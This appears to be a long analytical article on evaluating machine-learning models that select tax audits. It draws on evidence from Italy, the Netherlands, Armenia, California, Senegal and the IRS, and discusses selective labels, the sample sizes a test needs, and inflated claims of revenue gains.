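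Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed testing a model by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose offices give files to inspectors more or less at random, and one inspector audits 30% of them while another audits 10%. The busier inspector's results show what a model would find if it chose a third of those audits. This is a weak test against random selection because it provides no results for the 70% of files that the busier inspector didn't audit. Where an authority audits less than 1% of returns, almost all of them have no audit results.

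*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgment to estimate missing outcomes for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether a patient would have recovered, so experts estimate what would have happened in the uncertain cases. Experienced examiners could do the same for unaudited returns, but if they miss nearly half of underreporting during a full audit, their guesses from the return alone would be a poor substitute for random audits.

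### Reweighting the audits that exist

Reweighting is meant to make the selected audits represent the whole pool. In the restaurant example, inspectors audited 1 restaurant in 20 and 1 landlord in 80, so each audited restaurant counts 20 times and each audited landlord 80 times. The audits found 80 restaurants and 19 landlords with understated returns, which gives an estimated total of 80 × 20 + 19 × 80, or 3,120. The estimated base rate is therefore 31.2%, but the true rate is 17%. The model's estimated hit rate is still 80%, so its lift appears to be 2.6 when it is really 0.5.

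The method fails because the audited restaurants don't represent the others. It works only if selection depends entirely on information the analyst has. Every kind of return must also have some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for a group with no audit results.

*VAT Tax Gap Prediction* (Tagliaferri, Scacciatelli and Alaimo Di Loro, 2020) applied reweighting to Italian businesses for 2011, when the tax agency audited around 2% of them. One model estimated each firm's chance of an audit from its tax data. A second predicted each firm's true tax base, giving more weight to audited firms whose estimated chance of an audit was low. The agency kept its selection criteria confidential, so the researchers had to assume that the available data captured them.

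The researchers compared reweighting with the Heckman correction, which the Italian agency already used. The Heckman correction models selection and evasion together and allows unrecorded factors, such as tip-offs, to affect both, but it assumes that those factors follow a joint normal distribution. It also works poorly when the same variables predict both selection and evasion, because the correction term is then nearly a linear function of those variables, and only its slight curvature separates its effect from theirs. Reweighting predicted better in their tests, but Italy's audits were not random, so the researchers had no representative sample to confirm either estimate.

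The newest methods handle more complications but still need the central assumption. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates how a model will perform in a new population when the old one has selective labels. A tax authority could use this method to judge a model for this year's returns from old audits. The method weights each known result to account for its chance of being observed and how common such cases are in the new population, then combines the weights with predictions of the model's errors. On hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected only for selective labels or only for the change in population.

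Reweighting assumes that selection depends only on recorded features and that those features predict outcomes in the same way in both populations. Ulichney and Coston note that the available data don't allow a direct test of either assumption. Reweighting can help an authority decide which models to trial, but its results are weak evidence that a model beats random selection.

### How many audits a test needs

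The usual standard for a test is 5% significance and 80% power. If the two methods were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If they differed by the amount the authority wants to detect, it would notice 80% of the time. For hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number of audits needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. To compare yield in money instead of hit rates, the squared standard deviations of the two groups' adjustments replace the terms in square brackets, and the difference in yield per audit replaces p₁ − p₂. The examples below assume that random selection has a hit rate of 17% and that, in both groups, the standard deviation of the adjustments is five times random selection's average yield.

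| Difference to detect | Audits in each group |
|---|---|
| Model's hit rate is 34% | 100 |
| Model's hit rate is 20% | 2,600 |
| Model's hit rate is 14% | 2,300 |
| Model's hit rate is 8.5% | 240 |
| Model's yield is 50% higher or lower | 1,600 |
| Model's yield is 20% higher or lower | 9,800 |

Small differences take many audits to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. Comparing average adjustments takes more audits than comparing hit rates, because a few huge adjustments can change a group's average. Even if the standard deviation were only three times the average, detecting a 20% difference in yield would take about 3,500 audits per group. Capping extreme adjustments, as Henderson and colleagues did at the 99th percentile, reduces the number required, but the test then ignores part of the largest adjustments, which may be where a model is most useful.

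The two groups can differ in size. An authority that uses a model will already have plenty of model-selected audits, so the size of the random group usually limits the test. Even with unlimited model-selected audits, detecting a 20% difference in yield would take about 4,900 random audits.

### How often an authority can know its model is worse

An authority that does 10,000 audits a year and selects a tenth of them at random can detect a fairly small drop in the hit rate, from 17% to about 13.5%, within a year. In the same time, it can detect a shortfall in money only if the model yields about 47% less than random selection. Detecting a shortfall of about 20% would take five years of combined results, during which the model, the tax law and taxpayers' behaviour may all change.

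If an authority does 500 audits a year and selects 50 of them at random, the model's hit rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2% for the authority to have an 80% chance of noticing. A small authority can therefore use a bad model for years without being able to show that it is worse than random selection. The authority would do better to run one larger test before adopting the model. About 240 audits per group would probably be enough to detect a model as bad as the one in the restaurant example.

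The IRS is large enough to do much better, but it has cut its random sample. The table uses the sample sizes GAO reports and the same assumed standard deviation. It assumes simple random sampling and far more model-selected audits than random ones.

| Tax year | Random audits | Smallest detectable shortfall in yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | 7% |
| 2015 | 14,200 | 12% |
| 2017 | 4,000 | 22% |
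| 2021 | 1,500 | 36% |

Models for particular groups are even harder to test. The IRS's redesigned random sample covers fewer than 500 earned income tax credit claims a year, down from over 2,500 under the old design, according to GAO.

So an authority can often detect that a model has a much lower hit rate than random selection if it does a few hundred random audits. It can rarely establish that a model finds somewhat less money, and without random audits it can hardly ever be sure of either.

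An agency can run random audits and still not compare its model with them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found in 2025 that the IRS had tested its models for individual returns in pilots with random samples and control groups, but only before deployment. The IRS had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether its AI models did better than the methods they replaced. Its large-business division had used one model to help select corporate returns since March 2021 but had no specific data on the results of those audits.

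## Revenue gains when models replace existing selection

An authority that already selects audits with inspectors or rules needs to know how much more revenue it would find by using a model. Researchers can simulate this gain by having a model choose among returns whose audit results they already have. Realised gains, which come from audits that an authority carried out because a model selected them, are much less common. The most detailed simulation uses Italian data.

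Battaglini and colleagues used about 19 million returns from Italian sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012 and the results of 257,701 audits. Inspectors in 288 local offices had chosen which returns to audit. The researchers trained random forests of 1,000 trees on 80% of the audited taxpayers and tested them on the other 20%. The forests used about 250 variables, including turnover, costs, sector and province. One forest predicted detected evasion and another predicted recovered evasion. The researchers counted evasion as recovered only if the taxpayer paid on time and in full, so their figures for recovered evasion are probably too low.

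The inspectors were already good at finding errors. In a 2022 working paper on the same project, with a larger set of audits, Battaglini and colleagues report that 74% of audits detected some evasion. The average amount detected was €14,520, but the median was €1,914. A better selection method could therefore raise the hit rate by about a third at most, but it could raise the yield much more by finding the few large evaders.

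### Four ways to change the Italian audit list

The agency may audit a return for up to five years after filing. The researchers treated audits from the first three years as the existing selection and audits from the last two as possible replacements. Within each office, they removed the 10% of early audits with the lowest predictions. They then compared four policies, measuring gains and losses against the amount found in all the early audits.

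| Policy | What replaces the dropped audits | Detected evasion | Recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| C | Average later audits | +6.5% (€29 million a year) | +7.4% (€7 million) |
| B | The forest's top picks among returns audited later | +39% (€175 million) | +29% (€28 million) |
| D | The forest's top picks among all available returns, including those never audited | +83% (€373 million) | +65% (€63 million) |

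Policy A shows that the forest can identify audits that find little evasion. The tenth of audits that were dropped had found only 3.1% of the evasion, less than a third of the average per audit. Policy C gains roughly 7% because it replaces them with average audits, which add back about 10%.

Most of the gain in Policy B comes from choosing good replacements. To raise the total by 39% after losing 3.1%, the replacements must find about 42% of the original total with a tenth of the audits. On average, each replacement therefore finds about 4.2 times as much as an early audit.

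Policy B swaps returns only within the same local office. Allowing swaps across a province raises the gain in detected evasion to 43%, across a region to 48%, and across the whole country to 50%, so most of the benefit is available without moving audits between offices. But the gain falls to 18% if each replacement must come from the same income group or business sector as the audit it replaces, so about half of the original gain depends on auditing different kinds of taxpayers.

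The gains of 39% and 29% come from two different forests, so an agency can't get both. Choosing replacements by predicted detected evasion raises detected evasion by 39% but recovered evasion by only 10%. Choosing them by predicted recovered evasion raises recovered evasion by 29% and detected evasion by 8%. The correlation between the two predictions is 0.55, partly because people who evade large amounts often don't pay.

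### The wider pool and its extra assumption

The never-audited returns in Policy D have no audit results, so Battaglini and colleagues used the forest's own predictions instead. This assumes that a never-audited return would yield as much as an audited one with the same recorded features, so selective labels could make the predictions too high. They call the Policy D results speculative.

The size of the pool also explains much of the 83% gain. In the working paper, Battaglini and colleagues repeated the exercise on random samples of the wider pool, each as large as the pool of later audits, and the gain was smaller than in Policy B. With millions of returns to choose from, the forest can fill the list with returns that have exceptionally high predictions, so the 83% estimate is correct only if those predictions are accurate.

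The estimate is also unstable. When replacements must come from the same income group, the working paper gives a gain of 49% for the wider pool, while the published article gives 10%. The figures for later audits are much closer, at 22% and 18%. An agency could reasonably run a trial based on the 83% estimate, but it shouldn't use that figure in a budget.

### Whether later audits are fair stand-ins

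Policy B needs a weaker assumption, because every replacement has a real audit result. It assumes that auditing the return in the second year would have found the same amount as the actual audit did in the fourth or fifth. This is plausible, since the return is already fixed and describes a past year.

The researchers checked whether the later audits were unusual. Inspectors tended to audit businesses with higher turnover and income sooner. But among returns with similar predicted evasion, early and late audits found similar amounts, and officials said the selection criteria didn't depend on a return's age. In the working paper, replacing the dropped audits with average later audits gained 6.7%, and replacing them with average audits of any age gained 6.5%. This is good evidence that later audits resemble other audits.

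The simulated forest picks from a list that inspectors have already narrowed down. An office making its selection in the second year wouldn't have that list, so the returns on it may not resemble the ones the office can choose from. The working paper calls the gain a lower bound because inspectors had passed over these returns for three years. But inspectors eventually judged them worth auditing, which they never did for the vast majority of returns.

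Policy B can also raise the yield of early audits without raising the total. Suppose an office audits a baker in year two and finds nothing, then audits a builder in year four and finds €20,000. Policy B moves the builder to year two, which raises the yield of the early audits by €20,000. If the office then audits the baker in year four, it finds the same €20,000 over the whole period. To find more in total, it needs another return as good as the builder's, which would have to come from the never-audited pool.

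Finding the money sooner has some value, because a business may close before the agency can collect. The 39% shows that the forest can pick out large evaders among returns that inspectors consider worth auditing, but it is weaker evidence of how much extra tax Italy would find. The extra revenue over a full five-year cycle depends on how many similar returns nobody has audited.

### What a higher R-squared brought in

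The Italian study also shows the value of a more accurate model. Battaglini and colleagues repeated Policy B with ordinary regression, which predicts evasion from a weighted sum of the variables, and with lasso, a form of regression that discards less useful variables.

| | Random forest | Ordinary regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared, detected evasion | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Gain in detected evasion | 39% | 31% | 31% |
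| R-squared, recovered evasion | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Gain in recovered evasion | 29% | 26% | 23% |

The forest's R-squared for detected evasion is more than twice that of ordinary regression, but its gain in detected evasion is only about a quarter larger. The difference is eight percentage points, or roughly €36 million a year. For recovered evasion, ordinary regression delivers about nine tenths of the forest's gain, and the difference is three percentage points, or about €3 million a year.

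The yield formula explains part of this pattern, because it makes the gain proportional to the square root of R-squared. For detected evasion, that square root is about 0.36 for the forest and 0.24 for ordinary regression, so the formula predicts a 48% larger gain for the forest. The actual gain is 26% larger. For recovered evasion, the formula predicts a 10% larger gain for the forest, and the actual gain is 12% larger. The formula is more accurate for recovered evasion, probably because those amounts have fewer extreme values and so are closer to the bell curve it assumes.

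The forest's advantage is greatest among the returns with the highest predictions. The top 1% of returns chosen by the forest averaged €65,667 more evasion than the top 1% chosen by ordinary regression. The bottom 1% are the audits to drop, so less evasion is better there, and the forest's choices averaged €4,471 less.

The researchers first suspected that the forest did better because it could represent curved relationships and interactions between variables. They added both to the regressions, but the gains hardly changed. They now think that the regressions extrapolate badly beyond the data, so a business with unusual accounts can get an absurdly high prediction and go to the top of the audit list. A forest can't extrapolate this way because its predictions are averages of past results. This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers present it as a conjecture.

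Better data can matter as much as a better algorithm. In the working paper, a forest limited to 20 basic variables had an R-squared of 0.072, not far above that of ordinary regression with all 255. However, the lasso model for recovered evasion kept only 19 variables and still raised it by 23%.

According to Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA recommended that the IRS improve its selection models with ensemble methods where appropriate. These methods combine many models, as a random forest does. In Italy, such a change would have been worthwhile, but a much simpler model would have produced most of the simulated gain.

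### Dutch VAT refunds and income tax

The Netherlands has one of the clearest cases of an improvement achieved in practice. The national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, examined two risk models that the tax administration was using in *Datagedreven selectie van aangiften door de Belastingdienst* (2019). One model selected income tax returns, and the other selected claims for VAT refunds, which businesses can make when they have paid more VAT on purchases than they have collected on sales.

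The VAT model replaced a set of rules, so the auditors could compare the two. The tax administration had tested both on a sample in which staff checked each selected return in full. The hit rate was 17% with the rules and 34% with the model. The administration estimated that the model brought in an extra €60 million a year.

The number of checks also rose, from 32,000 a year to 40,000, so the €60 million may not all be due to the model. At those hit rates, the rules would have found about 5,400 incorrect claims a year, and the model finds about 13,600. With only 32,000 checks, the model would still have found at least 10,900, so about two thirds of the additional errors come from better selection and the rest from more checks.

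*Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019), the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, describes the €60 million as additional tax receipts without mentioning that it is the tax administration's own estimate. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the auditors' calculations. They reconstructed the model and applied it to 51,459 refund claims with known results, and the corrections across all those claims totalled almost €40 million. The two figures probably cover different claims or count savings differently. The doubled hit rate is much stronger evidence of the model's benefit than the €60 million estimate.

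Checking the 13,000 highest-scoring claims in the same file would find €20 million. Checking 13,000 at random would find about €10 million, so the lift in money is about 2. Checking the next 13,000 by score would add only €10 million, about what random selection would add.

The income tax model was less useful because it gave only the probability that a return contained an error, so inspectors had to read the whole return to find it. The old rules flagged a specific item, such as a deduction for gifts above the legal limit. Inspectors made little or no use of the model's scores for entrepreneurs and company directors, whose returns are often complicated, and often used the rules instead.

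The administration originally planned to replace the rules with the model but combined them instead. It sorted returns into a ten-by-ten grid by their scores from the rules and the model. In 2016 it used this grid to cut a backlog of 816,000 flagged returns to 350,000. It also built separate models for different parts of individuals' returns, such as the section on home ownership, so inspectors would know what to check.

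The auditors couldn't establish whether the income tax model did better than the rules. Staff used both together and spent part of their time checking prescribed items. The rules could also flag people who had paid too much, while the model was used only to find extra revenue.

The income tax model's yield was low. In the auditors' test, checking the 1,600 highest-scoring individual returns would find €500,000, or about €310 per return, and finding €1 million would take 3,700 checks. By comparison, the first 13,000 VAT checks found about €1,500 each. The auditors concluded that the income tax model did not separate risky returns from safe ones very well. In 2015 the government expected the wider programme to reduce unpaid tax by €750 million a year, but four years later the auditors could not tell whether it would.

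### Armenian firms and Californian restaurants

Armenia's tax authority gives its auditors an unranked list of risky firms. *Improving Tax Audit Efficiency Using Machine Learning* (2022) tests whether ranking the firms would help. Its model uses gradient boosting to predict whether an audit will lead to a fine. The model was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.71.

The researchers then looked at the results of 2020 audits. Among the tenth of firms with the highest scores, 62% of audits led to a fine, compared with an average of 45%. That is a lift of about 1.4, although the paper's conclusion gives 1.85. The paper treats the existing selection as a random draw from the list of risky firms, so the 45% is the hit rate of the current system. The hit rate among all Armenian firms could be lower, which would make the model's lift over true random selection higher.

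Results exist only for firms that the authority audited, so they are missing for many of the firms the model would choose. In a test on 2019 data, the model flagged 2,504 firms. A second model, built to imitate the authority's own selection, would have chosen 1,399 of them. Using the first model would add the other 1,105 to the audit list, but these are the firms with the least evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can say very little about how much money the authority could recover, because they count any fine as fraud, whatever its size.

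The Californian evidence is weaker. Chan, Tan and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Audit lead selection and yield prediction from historical tax data*, trained a neural network to predict which sales tax audits of restaurants would yield more than a threshold based on the cost of an audit. Of the records the network flagged, 40.1% were above the threshold, compared with 23% of all audited records. This suggests a lift of about 1.7 over the existing selection.

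The study started with 10,067 businesses and kept 8,647 after a first round of filtering, but only 510 of those had usable audit results. Excluding businesses with unusual figures left 210. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for the final test, or only about 21 restaurants. The reported precision, recall and accuracy suggest that the share above the threshold was higher in that small group, nearer 30%, which would reduce the lift to about 1.3.

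One of the study's headings gives 65% as the share of the network's audit leads that are positive, but 65% is the network's overall accuracy in training. Its accuracy in the final test was 61.2%, lower than it would have been if the network had flagged nobody. The network could still be useful for choosing audits, as in the 1,000-return example, but the small sample leaves little reason for confidence. The researchers hope to test it with real audits in future.

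Chan and colleagues also describe earlier work by other US states. A pilot in Minnesota increased audit efficiency by 63%, a result the state's revenue department validated. In Texas, audits selected with data mining led to larger sales tax adjustments than those selected with either of two sets of rules.

### Results from working tax authorities

Tax authorities increasingly publish large figures for revenue linked to AI. Austria's finance ministry announced in August 2025 that AI had helped generate an extra €354 million in 2024, RegFollower reports. Its analytics centre used machine learning and text mining on 6.6 million tax cases to look for false returns and shell companies. Pinsent Masons' *UK firms warned following HMRC AI-powered tax crackdown* reports that AI and data analytics helped the UK's HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) protect £10 billion in 2025–26, out of a record £50.2 billion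 from its compliance work.

These figures describe real money, but they don't measure the gain from better selection. If AI flags a company that owes £1 million and an inspector would have chosen it anyway, the authority can truthfully say that AI helped collect £1 million, even though it gained nothing over existing selection. To estimate the gain, the authority would need to know what its previous method would have found with the same staff.

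In Ecuador, an algorithm analysed the clients of "ghost firms", which exist mainly on paper and can supply false invoices. The findings helped auditors choose cases and led to an 81% increase in additional taxes collected, according to the International Growth Centre (IGC), an economic research organisation. Similar tools in India raised auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points. Both are realised gains, but only Ecuador's is measured in money. Ghost firms are an unusually easy target because invoices link them to their clients, so the results may not carry over to undeclared cash income, such as a plumber's.

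Another IGC article cites a risk algorithm in Paraguay as an example of how AI can raise hit rates. It also reports that machine-learning inspections in an Indian state accurately identified ghost firms but did not necessarily improve enforcement. Better identification brings in more tax only if the authority can act on it.

Newer projects are still at the simulation stage. A World Bank brief (2025) describes a prototype for selecting audits that its developers tested on anonymised data from Georgia's revenue service. The prototype had a "promising accuracy rate", but the revenue service can't work out from accuracy on past cases how much more tax its auditors would find.

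An agency's total audit revenue doesn't show whether it has become better at choosing audits either, because revenue also depends on staffing, the economy and tax law. Umesh (2026), in *US IRS audit revenue falls 35% to $6.5bn*, reports a steep drop for fiscal 2025. The IRS also lost many of its examination and collection staff that year, so revenue could have dropped even if its selection had improved.

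## Models that selected poorly, and why

In 2018 Senegal's tax authority began using a risk score to select half of its planned full audits and much of its programme of smaller ones. Inspectors selected most of the rest, and the audits they selected found more evasion than those selected by the score. The authority also selected some firms at random, so the experiment allows a rare comparison between a risk score in actual use and random selection.

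### How Senegal tested its risk score

Until then, inspectors had chosen every audit by judgement, usually avoiding firms with low turnover and firms they had audited recently. The new design covered the country's two main kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep asking for information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to target enforcement at scale?*, report that half of the full audits were chosen by inspectors and half by using the score. Most of the desk audits were also split equally between these two methods, but 364 were chosen by lottery. These were all in the 2018 and 2019 programmes, where they made up a fifth of the planned desk audits.

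To build the score, the researchers combined each firm's tax declarations with records from customs, government purchasing and the firm's trading partners. They calculated four indicators of discrepancies, such as declared turnover below what the customs records implied, and six of anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Larger inconsistencies earned more points, and discrepancies carried more weight because an anomaly may only reflect a bad year. The score was the weighted total over four years.

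The researchers set the weights by judgement rather than deriving them from past audits, because few audit results existed in digital form and they wanted a formula that inspectors could follow. They tried a random forest early on, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators.

### Which Senegal result is the latest

The main result has changed a great deal between versions of the study:

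| Version | Score's audits, compared with inspectors' |
|---|---|
| January 2022 working paper | 4 points less likely to start; similar amounts of evasion |
| 2025 discussion paper | 18 points less likely to take place; 89% less evasion |
| Current World Bank paper | 17 points less likely to take place; 47% less evasion |

The 2022 paper used incomplete audit results, and the researchers said they would add better data. Another abstract, by Brockmeyer, also reports similar amounts of evasion, and adds that audits selected by the score were faster and needed fewer staff.

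The 89% figure is out of date. It appears in the Bachas and colleagues discussion paper and in an older copy of the World Bank's listing, but the current listing and *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) both give 47%. The package contains the code behind the results, and in January 2026 World Bank reviewers ran it on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main paper. This confirms that the code produces the published results, but not that the researchers chose the best way to measure evasion.

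Neither abstract explains the change from 89% to 47%. The gap in audits carried out hardly changed, so the cause is probably the evasion data or the way the researchers measured them. Using logarithms could produce a change that large. Suppose inspectors choose ten firms to audit and a risk score is used to choose ten. Five of the inspectors' audits find €10,000 each, four of the score-based audits do, and the rest find nothing. The score-based audits find 20% less money. But if an analyst adds €1 to each result so that zeros have a logarithm, averages the logarithms and converts the difference back to a percentage, the shortfall appears to be 60%. This is only a guess about the Senegal study, but the example shows how much such percentages can depend on the calculation when many audits find nothing.

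### The risk score against a lottery

Inspectors knew which cases they had chosen themselves, but the score's cases and the random ones were both labeled "New methods", so inspectors couldn't tell those apart by label. Any general reluctance to work on other people's choices should have affected both groups equally, so comparing the score's cases with the random ones tests the score better than comparing them with the inspectors' own choices.

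In the 2018 and 2019 programmes, inspectors started 32% of the desk audits that the score chose, 33% of the random ones and 50% of their own. Another table in the 2022 paper, for offices around Dakar in 2019, shows a wider gap, with inspectors starting 49% of the score's cases and 58% of the random ones. The same table gives these results:

| Dakar area, 2019 | Inspectors | Risk score | Lottery |
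|---|---|---|---|
| Audits ending in an adjustment | 57% | 31% | 31% |
| Evasion found, as a share of turnover | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Average days spent on a case | 41 | 19 | 5 |

On this measure, the score did only as well as random selection. Even that may overstate its performance, because the cases it selected include full audits, which found problems somewhat more often, while the random cases were all desk audits.

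The score does better when the comparison is limited to desk audits. After allowing for the tax office, the year and the firm's type of business, Bachas and colleagues found that, compared with the inspectors' cases, the score's cases were 8 percentage points less likely to end in an adjustment and the random cases 15 points less likely. Given the average for all desk audits, those gaps imply hit rates of very roughly 72% for inspectors, 64% for the score and 57% for random selection, so the score's lift in hits was about 1.1.

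Even that small advantage could be due to chance. Inspectors started only 119 of the random audits and 300 of those the score selected, so the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 760 audits in each group. When desk audits found something, the amounts were too similar to show that either method did better.

The evidence therefore fits anything from a score slightly worse than random selection to one that is clearly but modestly better. It comes from preliminary data from 2022, and the later abstracts don't mention the random audits.

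The inspectors' own record was also uneven. Almost three quarters of the desk audits they started were not in the annual programme. These unplanned audits were 21 percentage points less likely to end in an adjustment than planned ones, and no more likely to do so than audits chosen by lottery. The inspectors' advantage over the score came from the firms they put on their annual list.

### Poor predictions or reluctant inspectors?

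Over three years, inspectors started 57% of the full audits they had selected themselves and 44% of those selected using the risk score. Some evasion in the second group could therefore have gone undetected because inspectors chose not to start the audits, rather than because the score predicted poorly.

As a rough calculation from the latest figures, suppose inspectors carried out 57% of the audits they chose and 40% of those selected by the score, a gap of 17 points. If both kinds of audit found the same amount, the score's list would uncover 30% less evasion simply because inspectors worked on fewer of its cases. For the shortfall to reach 47%, each completed audit on the score's list would also have to find about 24% less. On these assumptions, unworked cases explain slightly more than half of the shortfall. But the abstract doesn't specify whether the 47% refers to planned or completed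 audits. If it refers to completed audits, the score's list would have uncovered 63% less evasion per planned audit.

Inspectors' reluctance is also hard to separate from poor prediction because inspectors may have good reason to avoid a case. The results for full audits suggest they often did. For firms with no records from customs or other outside sources, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start cases the score selected than cases they chose themselves, and the score's cases that they did start were 11 points less likely to end in an adjustment. For firms with such records, inspectors were almost as likely to start the score's cases as their own, and the ones they started were about 10 points more likely to end in an adjustment.

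The score worked best for firms whose declarations could be checked against outside records, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. For the others, the score was based on the firm's own figures and comparisons with similar firms, while an inspector might know the owner, the street or the trade.

For a random selection of desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors either the firm's combined data or a list of its main risks. This made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start those audits but no more likely to find anything. If the score had been identifying evasion that inspectors couldn't see, a list of the main risks should have helped them find it.

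Firm size explains part of the difference in money. The firms inspectors chose had an average turnover about 60% higher than those selected using the score. Inspectors almost never chose firms declaring less than 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000), while low declared turnover raised a firm's risk score. Catching a small firm that hides 40% of its turnover can bring in less than catching a large one that hides 5%. However, inspectors were less likely to start the cases selected using the score even when the firms were the same size.

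The researchers simulated a machine-learning alternative with a random forest and concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. The simulation could learn only from audits that took place, so it may have missed kinds of evasion that nobody was looking for. Still, together with the early random forest, it suggests that the simple formula was not the main weakness.

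When Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr registered their trial (*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, 2019), they noted that letting inspectors choose whom to audit could allow discrimination. A risk score might have limited such abuses, but according to the latest version of the paper, this one did not reduce corruption.

### A corporate score that ranked money better than errors

The IRS uses the Discriminant Analysis System to score the returns of corporations with at least $10 million in assets, with separate formulas for companies of different sizes. Within each size group, it ranks returns by score and divides them into six bands, with the top 10% in the first band and the next 15% in the second.

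TIGTA's *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020) examined 10,755 of the resulting audits, which closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. Of these, 47% ended with no change. The rate was 55% for the 7,831 returns that the system selected, but 26% for another 2,748 that examiners added.

That comparison between the score and the examiners is unfair because the added returns were from the same companies for earlier or later years, and an examiner who has found an error in one year has good reason to look for it in another. TIGTA checked whether audits in the higher bands had lower no-change rates, as they should if the ranking works, but it didn't compare the score with random selection.

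Audits in the top score band ended in no change only slightly less often than audits in the bottom band (44% versus 49%), and the rate peaked at 54% in the fifth band. If the audited returns in each band were typical of the band, auditing the top band would produce at most about 1.2 times as many hits as auditing the same number of returns at random. The true lift could be higher, because whoever chose to audit the low-scoring returns may have had information that the score lacked.

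The amounts of money tell a different story:

| Company assets | No-change rate, top band | No-change rate, bottom band | Dollars per return, top band | Dollars per return, bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10–50 million | 47% | 41% | $117,421 | $25,702 |
| $50–100 million | 53% | 52% | $106,086 | $19,894 |
| $100–250 million | 47% | 60% | $89,224 | $44,317 |
| $250–500 million | 37% | 55% | $1,768,214 | −$71,726 |
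| $500 million–$1 billion | 30% | 41% | $103,394 | $25,703 |
| $1–5 billion | 20% | 40% | $1,187,965 | $629,268 |

In the smallest companies, audits in the top band were more likely to end without a change than audits in the bottom band, yet they found over four times as much money. Audits in the top band found more money than those in the bottom band in every size group in the table, but the bands in between were often out of order. For companies worth $500 million to $1 billion, audits in the fifth band found $512,626 per return, about five times as much as those in the top band. Averages like these can depend on a few enormous adjustments, so they are weak evidence about any single band. Still, the consistent gap between top and bottom suggests that the score gave some information about how much money an audit would find.

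The IRS designed the formulas it introduced in 2016 mainly to find more tax per audit, and secondarily to lower the no-change rate. A high no-change rate alone therefore doesn't show that they failed at their main task, though they selected only a fifth of the audits that TIGTA studied. For the next version, the IRS reversed these priorities.

The IRS and TIGTA also disagreed about how to count audits that end with a refund to the company. In its routine performance figures, the IRS counted these refunds as zero, while TIGTA subtracted them. For the top band of the smallest companies, the IRS's method raised the average from $117,421 to $130,125, or by 11%. The IRS wanted figures that matched those of its other divisions, but subtracting refunds is the right way to measure how much an audit adds to revenue. A comparison with random audits is valid only if refunds are treated the same way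 in both groups.

The training data were also old. The IRS trained the version it released in April 2020 on returns for 2006 and 2007 and planned to test the formulas on returns for 2010 and 2011. It explained that large corporate audits take so long that complete results are available only after six or seven years. TIGTA suggested also testing the formulas on newer audits, including those that had already closed without a change, because high scores for many of the no-change returns would mean something was wrong. The IRS declined, saying that an incomplete set of recent returns would add little.

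Some of the old results were also unreliable as labels. For example, if an examiner had checked only a company's foreign tax credit and found it correct, the developers counted the whole return as compliant, even if the company had understated its sales. They accepted this risk, but a formula trained on such data can learn to give low scores to returns whose errors nobody looked for.

In a survey, the division's employees most often attributed the high no-change rate to the quality of assigned cases, a flawed process for assessing risk and too little time to do the work properly. A better score would help with case quality, but it wouldn't give examiners more time.

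### Models that look for unusual returns

The IRS has tried to avoid old training data by using models that need no audit results. Its Line Anomaly Recommender, introduced in March 2021, covers corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. For each line of a return, it calculates an expected amount from the other lines and compares it with the reported amount. Larger differences produce a higher risk score. The IRS uses the model in place of the Discriminant Analysis System to find returns for training new examiners.

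A model that scores returns by how unusual they are can learn from the latest returns as they arrive, without waiting six years for audit results. But an unusual return may be correct. Suppose a flood damages a restaurant, which reports $30,000 of repairs when similar restaurants report $5,000. The return is accurate but gets a high score. Another restaurant leaves a tenth of its sales off the books and hides a matching share of its purchases. Its figures stay in proportion, so it gets a low score. Without audit results, the model can't learn which differences are signs of unpaid tax.

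TIGTA's May 2025 report recommended learning from completed audits, which would help here, for example by showing which issues repeatedly prove unproductive. The IRS agreed to do this if staffing allows. Before introducing the corporate model, the IRS tested it on past audits but did not run a randomised trial, which its own staff called the highest standard of testing. Past audits are a weak substitute because they show outcomes only for the returns the IRS chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels.

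The similar model for individual returns has a built-in assumption about the direction of misreporting, since people who cheat usually report too little income or too many expenses. A return with surprisingly high income is also unusual but is a poor audit target. That model did go through a controlled pilot, and the pilot's mixed results are a reason to test the corporate model the same way.

### Large partnerships: 33 unchanged audits out of 36

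The IRS's model for large partnerships also flags unusual returns, such as those with high expenses compared with other partnerships. Specialists contribute a list of risky transactions. The IRS tested the model before using it but did not run a pilot.

According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the model analysed 282,884 partnership returns for tax year 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. IRS staff reviewed 150 of these more closely, across different industries. They chose 78 for audit and later added related partnerships, for a total of 82. The results therefore reflect staff judgement as well as the model, and they don't show what would have happened if the IRS had simply audited the highest-scoring returns.

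By the end of 2025, 36 of the 82 cases had closed, 33 of them (92%) with no change. The no-change rate for all partnership audits for the same tax year was 47%. The other three closed cases ended either with an adjustment or without an audit, and TIGTA withheld the number of each. Another 43 audits were still open, and three cases had no examiner yet.

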